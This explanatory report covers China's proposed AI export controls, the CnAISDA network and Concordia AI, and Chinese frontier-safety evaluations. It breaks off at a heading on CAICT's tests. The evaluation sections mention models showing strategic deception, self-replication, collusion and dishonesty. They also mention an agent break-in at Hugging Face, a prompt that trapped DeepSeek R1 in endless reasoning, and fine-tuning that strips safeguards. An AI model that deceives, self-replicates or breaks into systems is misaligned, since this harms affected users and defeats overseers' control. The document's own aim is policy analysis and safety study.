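MOFCOM later told reporters that it had listened to the main companies before drafting its rules, according to answers reprinted by the technology site ITHome. It did not say what they had objected to, but their business interests offer some clues. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that a Chinese company must be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model running on the developer's own computers. A strict licence for every open release would have hurt Zhipu badly, and the draft contains no such requirement. The omission is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with MOFCOM's stated support for open source.

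On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The public could comment until 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposals.

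The announcement also requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register the export with MOFCOM first. This rule took effect immediately and applies until the ministries finish revising the catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions and suggests that officials want better data before deciding what to license.

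### What the draft covers and who must register

The AI list consists of six prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The entry that matters most to open-weight developers would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and architecture. It applies if the model meets any one of three conditions:

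1. The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual calculations, to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised skills, usage, training efficiency or safety.

The first condition is not yet relevant, because the largest Chinese training runs are at about a fifth of that level, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. Four Chinese models had passed the size threshold by 20 October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The ranking condition is the broadest and the least predictable, because the draft does not name a ranking body and a developer could need a licence if its model ranked in the world's top ten on a single narrow measure, such as safety.

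Other entries concern a model's training data or its uses. The American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists proposed bans on exporting AI that generates and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The bans would also cover agents built for such sensitive settings and models trained on what China classifies as "core data". AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met specified benchmarks.

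None of the AI entries Akin describes is about help with biological or chemical weapons. The draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them under biomedicine, and they are laboratory methods rather than model capabilities.

The exporter must decide for itself whether a technology is on the list. It must register when it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add further cases by notice. Registration is separate from the proposed licences and does not mean officials have approved a model's safety.

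### How the draft treats open weights

Whether the controls apply depends on how foreign users would get the model. The table shows the proposed treatment of a model whose technology is on the restricted list.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
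| On the developer's own cloud abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | A licence |
| As a new open-source release | A licence, which may be automatic |
| As technology already public through open-sourcing | Outside the controls |

Open weights are therefore not exempt, but developers would face few obstacles to publishing them. MOFCOM calls the automatic procedure 即报即出, which Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) translates as "immediate approval upon filing". Once published, the technology would no longer be subject to the controls.

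A developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one known foreign hospital, but could get an automatic one to release them to everyone. This is odd as a way to limit misuse, and makes sense only if the state values open source for other reasons.

MOFCOM offers the shortcut for restricted technologies but not prohibited ones, so a developer could not use it to publish a banned hacking tool. The ministry has not yet settled the details and could attach conditions in the final rules.

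Early cases suggest that filing is quick. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registrations show that large developers will submit an open release to MOFCOM when the law requires it. They did not open a new market, because foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models.

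### What officials examine

The registration form requires details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. According to ChinaTalk, it also requires a secrecy grade and an explanation of any export without a contract. That explanation may be how MOFCOM learns about open releases. Officials could use these answers to trace where a technology is going, but not to judge whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.

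How officials would review licence applications is less clear. Some of the cyber entries define controlled technologies by performance benchmarks, so a developer may have to measure its model's cyber skills. But neither the announcement nor the detailed analyses by Akin and ChinaTalk describe a test of a model's safeguards, or of what it can do after someone removes them. Approval on filing would also leave hardly any time for such a test.

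A safety review could still fit into this system. MOFCOM could require evidence of testing for cyber and biological misuse before automatically approving an open release, and could ask another body to check that evidence. Officials can already request it before publication, through the registration system.

### Technology, security and misuse

The draft reflects three motives, one of which is to keep valuable technology in China. This motive best fits the thresholds for leading models, the controls on chip designs, the entries on very large computing clusters and the duty to register a change of foreign control. ChinaTalk connects that duty to Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*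 (2026), Chinese analysts defended the revision as a way to prevent the "outflow of core technologies".

National security, which Beijing defines broadly, explains the entries on sensitive data and on agents for government and defence systems. It probably also explains some less obvious entries, such as translation technology for China's minority languages.

The aim of preventing misuse is clearest in the entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities. MOFCOM's spokesperson warned that such tools could threaten humanity's shared security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (2026). The spokesperson also named keeping AI under human control as an aim, although no entry on the list includes a test for loss of control.

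Chinese leaders do not separate these motives neatly. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described intellectual property protection as a matter of national security. But the distinction matters to anyone who hopes the rules will reduce severe risks. A size-based licensing requirement may delay a 2-trillion-parameter model without changing it, and a developer could avoid the threshold by building a slightly smaller model. RANE describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, yet no Zhipu model had reached 2 trillion parameters by October.

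The cyber entries may already have had more effect. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities in the weeks around the proposal, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. A company unsure whether officials would treat a general model as a hacking tool has good reason to reduce those abilities. The evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, and other motives are possible. Alibaba also earns money by keeping models closed, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, publicly warned in November that cyber and biological abilities would soon be strong enough to do harm.

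Delays are even harder to interpret, and a late Chinese model is not, by itself, evidence of a successful safety review. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was expected in November but fell behind schedule. A source said new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Someone close to Moonshot's operations said losing all access to these centres could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

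### Pressure to keep releasing

Beijing has strong reasons to keep the review light. Xi called for more open source in a July 2026 speech where he also warned about loss of control, and China presents its free models as a gift to poorer countries. That month, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and MOFCOM has promised members easier access to Chinese technology. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

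Open weights also help China cope with its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put China's computing power at five per cent of America's. Developers around the world improve the models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models. Government and military users can run them offline on classified data. If MOFCOM discouraged publication, it would weaken a policy that serves other parts of the state.

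Foreign dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing influence. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it chose. But uncertainty may drive customers away before Beijing does so. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian businesses might have to worry about future releases and commercial use.

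Competition discourages any single developer from delaying or withholding a release. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. A company that tests for two extra months may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. The draft could make this worse in the short term because its controls don't cover technology already in the public domain, which gives companies a reason to publish before the final rules arrive. In the longer term, a common testing requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, since every Chinese competitor would have to wait too. ByteDance and other companies that keep their best models closed would have little reason to oppose it.

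### Could foreign governments use the fear of cyber misuse?

One argument for foreign influence is that if criminals used a Chinese model to shut down hospitals abroad, the harm would undercut China's claim to offer safe AI to the world. Foreign governments could cite such cases to press for stricter release rules. MOFCOM's description of the controls as a contribution to international AI governance offers some support for this argument. The *Global Times* commentary in November also used the ban on malicious-code technology as its main example of Chinese responsibility.

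The draft points more to self-protection than to embarrassment as the motive. MOFCOM wants to protect critical infrastructure, defence and core government networks from malicious code, and the draft expressly mentions tools that could get around national security defences. Chinese hospitals and power stations are as exposed to an open-weight model as foreign ones. The consultations came before CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek, so that report cannot have prompted them. They came less than a month after Washington blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models.

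Beijing may also control cyber abilities for the less cooperative reason that it wants to keep the best tools for itself. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. Foreign complaints about how powerful the tools are could confirm their value.

The draft shows clearer signs of influence from foreign rules than from foreign criticism. Its threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's law on frontier models, and MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice. This doesn't prove that officials copied either text, but it suggests they will use a foreign measure when it is precise and easy to apply. They might also adopt a tested foreign method for deciding when a model is too good at hacking to publish.

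Foreign governments are therefore likely to have more influence by treating cyber misuse as a shared danger than by trying to shame Beijing. They could share technical evidence of attacks that would also work on Chinese systems, either in official talks or through Chinese security experts, and propose a specific test for MOFCOM to require before it grants automatic approval. This approach would be harder for biological misuse. Chinese officials also worry about pathogens, but no AI entry in the draft yet gives them a reason to ask a developer about them.

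## China's safety institute network and Concordia AI

A Chinese official who ignores a foreign critic may listen when a Tsinghua University professor makes the same point. An intermediary is a person or organisation that uses this difference by putting a foreign practice into Chinese terms, finding a Chinese institution to sponsor it, and bringing it to companies and officials. For severe risks, the main intermediaries are Concordia AI in Beijing and CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to an AI safety institute.

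### How an intermediary works

Getting safety information to Chinese companies is easier than getting them to act on it. The host of Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast that Anthropic sponsors, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. He reported that one big Chinese technology company has an AI agent write a daily summary of the American safety debate. That company can already find out what OpenAI has published, but it still needs a reason to act. A sponsoring organization can supply one if the company already has to deal with that organization over testing or standards.

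Several Western developers had published safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework, with red lines for risks such as biological misuse and self-replication, and offered it to developers as a guideline. AI Frontiers reported that the laboratory also evaluated models using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. In March 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of TC260's working group on AI safety, which gave the foreign practice a Chinese sponsor with influence over national standards. But the practice had not visibly spread to the big commercial developers, since Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no safety framework in June 2026.

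The podcast's host guessed that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own thresholds would be overstepping. If he is right, an intermediary would achieve more by getting a test into a TC260 standard than by persuading a company to write a framework. The explanation is less convincing for Zhipu, which had publicly promised to write a framework.

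Sponsors also change the message. When the AIIA wrote its own version of the commitments, it left out the Seoul thresholds and the promise to stop. A Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety told the podcast's host that *AI 2027* was "too political". People who work for universities and state think tanks tend to pass on what their employers can accept, so they are more likely to pass on a technical test than a warning about a race with America.

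### From Bletchley to Paris

Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, trace it to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. China attended, and some of its leading AI experts wanted a Chinese institute. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute, and websites appeared in the name of a Chinese institute, although the government had not announced one.

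CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Because it is a network, the government did not have to choose between the competing groups. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry. This last member is a surprising choice because it mostly supports industry and had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or represent development interests among members who care more about safety.

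In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document that went further than the AIIA Commitments. It called for scientific consensus on red lines and for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. The English version also proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposed early warnings without mentioning thresholds. A Western reader could therefore see a parallel with the Seoul Commitments that a Chinese official would miss.

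CnAISDA's leading figures already had good contacts abroad and in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Yao told Shanghai's AI conference in 2024 that humans would be eliminated "if we don't do anything". Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council and chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control.

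Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua, has been the main public voice of the network, although the network's website did not list her in 2025. In an article about the launch, she urged the major powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She would probably disagree with foreign advocates who want CnAISDA to ask Chinese companies to withhold model weights.

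### How CnAISDA differs from the British institute

The British and Chinese bodies both count as AI safety institutes in international discussions, but they do different jobs. The table shows the situation as of June 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Main work | Testing models, research and international cooperation | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
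| Resources | Set up with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff | No separate staff or budget |
| Model testing | Tests models itself | Some members test models under their own names |

Neither CnAISDA nor the British institute has the regulatory power to block a release. But the British institute has engineers who can find a dangerous flaw and show it to the developer, whereas CnAISDA would have to ask one of its members to look for one.

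In 2025, CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. A developer in Hangzhou had little reason to contact it, but did have reason to stay on good terms with its member CAICT. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invites companies to register for its safety tests. CnAISDA is therefore more likely to influence companies through its members than in its own name.

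### What has changed since the launch

In July 2025, five months after CnAISDA's launch, Huo Fupeng of the state economic planning agency said at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo spoke at a three-hour session organised by CnAISDA, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that advanced AI could be misused in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A new CAICT website also listed five more signatories of the industry commitments, including Honor and ZTE.

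One official's support does not commit the rest of the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, the ministries of industry, science and foreign affairs, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI.

CnAISDA's leaders gained more practical influence through TC260's working group, where CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair under Zhou, according to Concordia AI. CnAISDA's website listed both men among its leaders in 2025. They now help write national standards through TC260 rather than CnAISDA.

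Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao has led, also opened an AI safety hub in July 2026. The podcast's host attended the launch and heard speakers name Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models to follow. The hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, which would give China more of the bilingual specialists that intermediaries depend on.

There is no sign that CnAISDA itself has acquired staff, a budget or power over companies. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues after the July 2026 conference, argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because several organisations now share the work. He is right that technical ability matters more than organisational structure. But he also found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the strongest technical member, can legally require companies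 to hand over models before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so Z.ai or Alibaba might hesitate to share an unreleased model with it.

CnAISDA's effect on China's leaders is uncertain. Singer and colleagues saw a possible sign of influence in April 2025, when the Politburo called for systems to monitor AI risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. But the academic who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who is not among the CnAISDA leaders that AI Frontiers names. Zheng had not spoken publicly about the risk of AI exceeding human control until July 2025, when he warned that this might happen if AI were in charge of its own training, so concern had evidently spread beyond the network's best-known experts.

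Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered a simpler explanation in DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2026 speech. She wrote that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while their own companies lagged, and take it more seriously now that those companies are catching up. If she is right, the companies' progress created the demand for safety ideas, though CnAISDA's experts already had some ready. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, so they may be more open to a test or an emergency procedure than to an argument for stopping development.

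### The Beijing institute

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is separate from CnAISDA, although its director, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's leaders. Singer and colleagues describe the institute as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which has the same administrative rank as a province. It appears to test Chinese models, but there is no public sign that it can compel companies to take part in testing.

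Zeng's group has pushed Chinese research towards catastrophic and even existential risks, including those from AI agents and from AI used in science. In Triolo's view, the Shanghai laboratory builds testing tools, while Zeng's group and Tsinghua's governance institute work out which risks to test for and why. Zeng also passes ideas between China and the United States. He sits on a national committee on AI governance in China and was one of the experts who graded Chinese and American companies for the Future of Life Institute.

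### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive, according to Sixth Tone. Little else about its structure is public, and its budget, legal form and main funders are undisclosed. Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia researcher, helped write the first International AI Safety Report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her as a contributor.

Concordia is unusual in China, where most comparable work takes place in universities. The podcast's host found no Chinese equivalent of America's independent AI safety nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade a wealthy donor to support them for years. Legal form also matters, because a law in force since 2017 requires a foreign nonprofit to register with the police and have an official Chinese sponsor to open an office on the mainland.

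Much of Concordia AI's work is explaining China to foreigners. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published its 31st regular briefing on 29 October 2026. Concordia also publishes an annual report and runs a public platform that monitors risks from leading models.

Concordia AI's main event inside China is a safety forum at WAIC. According to Concordia, the speakers in July 2024 included Bengio, Zhou, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. They discussed safety research, testing, guidance for developers and international cooperation. Bengio and Zhou returned in 2026, when the forum also covered AI agents, open weights and AI that improves itself. During the 2025 conference, Concordia co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with researchers from Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment.

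The framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory is public, but outsiders have no record of any advice Concordia's staff give developers in private.

### The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI began its *State of AI Safety in China* series in 2023. For the spring 2024 edition, it collected papers on frontier safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found strong work on robustness (how well models withstand attacks and unusual inputs). Researchers were also testing more for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on bias and offensive content. There was less work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

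The 2026 edition, by Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026. It came out with an interactive website on 14 July, three days before WAIC opened.

The clearest finding is that Chinese researchers' output of frontier safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia's database. The podcast's host estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, so China may still be well behind, though by much less than many Americans assume. He also saw growth in interpretability research, and found that many Chinese papers closely resembled Western work on deception, self-replication and models that behave differently during tests.

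Companies were moving more slowly. According to the podcast, five of ten companies published safety evaluations. Such an evaluation can cover only ordinary harmful requests.

Institutions changed more visibly during the period the report covers. TC260 set up its working group, and CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark.

These findings fit a pattern in which researchers acted first, then standards bodies, then companies. The paper count doesn't measure company practice, because a university group can publish ten papers on deceptive models without any developer changing how it tests its next release.

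### Attendance and changed practice

Attendance is the easiest sign of influence to find, but it is weak evidence. More than 300 people from governments, universities, industry and other groups attended a Tsinghua forum at the 2026 conference, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Concordia's 2025 workshop also had participants from industry, but its confidentiality rules prevented anyone from identifying them, so outsiders can't tell whether they included someone who decides when a model is ready for release.

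The overall programme also changed less than the prominence of safety might suggest. Of the more than 100 forums at WAIC in 2025, Concordia counted 16 on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. According to AI Frontiers, many people at CnAISDA's panels were probably hearing about topics such as technical verification for the first time. Company engineers who found the discussion useful would still need time, computing power and a manager's permission to act on it.

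Joint publications are better evidence, because the authors have to agree on specific claims. The framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory shows that a state-backed Chinese developer was willing to publicly endorse red lines for severe risks, but not that Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek accepts them, since none of those companies wrote it.

Shared language in standards would be stronger evidence still, especially if TC260 had copied a specific threshold or test from the framework. TC260 added its principle on preventing loss of control two months after the framework appeared, but it had raised the danger a year earlier, so the timing doesn't show that it borrowed the idea. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China, cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into standards for generative AI, so a new safety clause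 may have nothing to do with severe risks, let alone with Concordia.

No public evidence yet connects either intermediary to a particular release decision, partly because private advice is hard to see and companies have little reason to credit an outside organisation for their caution. The most useful evidence would be a developer publishing its results against the framework's red lines and explaining what it changed in response.

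### Doubts about Concordia's independence

Concordia depends on official tolerance. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the model of AI governance China promotes abroad gives little attention to nongovernmental actors. An organisation that wants to stay in Beijing and take part in TC260's work can't easily campaign against the CAC or accuse the party of using safety rules for censorship. Concordia's silence on such subjects is therefore weak evidence that it sees no problem.

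Concordia's monitoring platform compares 47 models, and the podcast's host reports that Chinese models score below OpenAI's and Anthropic's on safety. Concordia publishes these results in Chinese and English, apparently without difficulty. Technical criticism of Chinese companies is evidently tolerated, at least when it doesn't touch on politics. Concordia owes its seat in the TC260 working group to the same tolerance, and a more confrontational organisation would probably not have one.

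Concordia also has an incentive to present Chinese efforts favourably. It promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and cooperation looks more worthwhile if foreigners believe China takes safety seriously. But some of its publications are unflattering. It called the companies' disclosures under the AIIA Commitments "relatively generic". In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August it announced that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

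Selective coverage is a more serious problem than flattery. A newsletter about AI safety reports the speeches, papers and draft rules that mention safety, and a foreigner who reads little else about China could conclude that safety dominates Chinese AI policy. Company staff who spoke with Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai mostly described safety as a matter of compliance, which helps correct that impression.

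If donors abroad pay for much of Concordia's work, Chinese officials might treat its proposals as foreign influence, which would defeat the purpose of having an intermediary. Foreign readers may instead worry that an organisation so close to state institutions repeats the government's views. Concordia can address both concerns in part by publishing work that others can check, and its partnership with a state-backed laboratory should reassure officials. A public list of its funders would help foreign readers judge its independence but might give suspicious officials a reason to object.

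## Safety tests of Chinese models run in China

Engineers at a Chinese lab can dismiss a foreign warning as political more easily than they can dismiss malware that their own model wrote. Testers in Beijing and Shanghai can produce such evidence without involving a foreign government. The main public tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and CAICT.

### How a test can change practice

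In the simplest case, a tester finds a flaw and someone fixes it. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch, according to Concordia AI. Flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix after release, so testing these models does the most good beforehand. Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping, and DeepSeek could put a time limit only on its own service.

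Tests can also influence developers through their customers. A bank choosing between Qwen and GLM might prefer the model that resists attacks better, or at least ask the other developer to explain its model's weaker result. To do this, the bank needs published scores that name the models. Even then, most buyers probably care more about leaked data and faulty code than about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

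Finally, a regulator can adopt a test. For example, TC260 could add one for cyber or biological misuse to the standard for registering chatbots. Chinese rules on frontier AI don't currently require regular red-teaming. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI (2026) that the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

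A tester can't easily serve all these audiences at once. Developers will show more to a tester who keeps the results confidential, but then customers learn nothing from the test.

### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. Assessors consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. They then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.

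The framework has since reached a second version, and in November 2026 staff from Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted it for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the original yellow-zone advice, such as checking users' identities and filtering what they type, assumes the developer still controls access.

| Zone | Frontier models in general | Open-weight models |
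|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard precautions | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while assessing the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model, because an attacker can remove its safeguards. They want developers to fine-tune a model for harm before releasing it, to see what an attacker could get out of it. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release changes.

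The method's fourth factor is society's ability to withstand harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict them to countries with good defences. The recommendation to weigh the four factors together, rather than test each separately, also leaves a lot to judgement, so two competent assessors could reach different answers about the same model.

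### The evaluations from Shanghai

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an evaluation the laboratory published alongside the framework, covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical part. The testers drew on Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that gives a model tasks, and tools if it needs them, and scores the results. They tested Chinese and foreign models, and their references include DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Small 3.1.

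No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception and self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. DeepSeek had published V3's weights seven months earlier, so any advice about controlled release came too late for that model.

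The laboratory updated the evaluation in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has harder cyber scenarios, tests of whether one model can persuade another, and experiments on agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce the risks it measured, which gives developers a way to respond to bad results. But this version covers only five areas, leaving out collusion and, more seriously, biological and chemical risks, where the 2025 results were least conclusive.

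Developers can use these methods without handing over an unreleased model, and they can keep a bad result private. The laboratory's safety site lists two tools in AI45Lab's *Updates*: DeepSafe, which runs safety tests from more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan, which helps diagnose the problems those tests find.

Some of the laboratory's conclusions soon became outdated. Its researchers helped create PACEbench, a set of cyberattack tasks that includes whole networks and working defences, and tested seven frontier models on it in 2025. The models exploited some simple vulnerabilities, did much worse on networks with several machines, and never got past a web application firewall. Concordia AI reported that the researchers concluded current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July.

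### Concordia's risk monitor

In November 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow changes over time, which a single evaluation like the laboratory's does not show. Its first report covered models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, the platform gives each model a capability score for skills that could contribute to harm and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, then combines the two into a risk index.

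Concordia's summary of the first results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, doesn't give a formula for the index, so readers can't tell how far a better refusal rate makes up for greater skill. It does define a related measure, the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Three invented models show how it works:

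| Model | Capability score | Safety score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 60 | No, because A is more capable and less safe |
| C | 60 | 30 | Yes, because A and B are both safer |

A place on the frontier is a bad sign, despite the name. It can overstate the danger, though, since C is on the frontier but is the least capable of the three and may not be able to do much damage. Most of the real models on the frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

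Concordia's main finding was that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the past year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure tracks the highest index reached so far, so it can never fall. A 38 per cent rise in the index does not mean that a biological attack has become 38 per cent more likely.

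The trends for individual companies are more useful. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then less risky in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok.

The underlying tests show skills growing faster than safeguards. The top score on CyBench, a set of hacking competition tasks, rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and the top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. On a test of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of the models refused more than 80 per cent of them, and 35 per cent of the models refused less than 20 per cent.

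Concordia's evidence on loss of control is less direct. Concordia used MASK, a test of model honesty, as an early warning sign, and 30 per cent of the models scored below 50 out of 100. A dishonest model might well hide what it can do, but an honesty score does not measure whether a model would copy itself or resist being switched off.

Concordia also reported that open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores outside biology. These scores apply to models as their developers released them, but anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. An open-weight model can therefore pose very different risks from a closed model with the same score.

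### Later results from the monitor

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. This is probably because a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples and then count the refusals, but nobody has an equally simple method for stopping deception. Customers and regulators also complain about harmful answers, but rarely ask whether a model would try to escape.

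Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at Shanghai's AI conference on 19 July. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with increases of 50 per cent or less in the first report. If the new version uses harder tests or a different scale, some of the jump comes from the measurement rather than the models. Testing last year's models on the new version would show how much.

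At least part of the rise is probably real, because Chinese models became much more capable. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and roughly equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

### CAICT's tests

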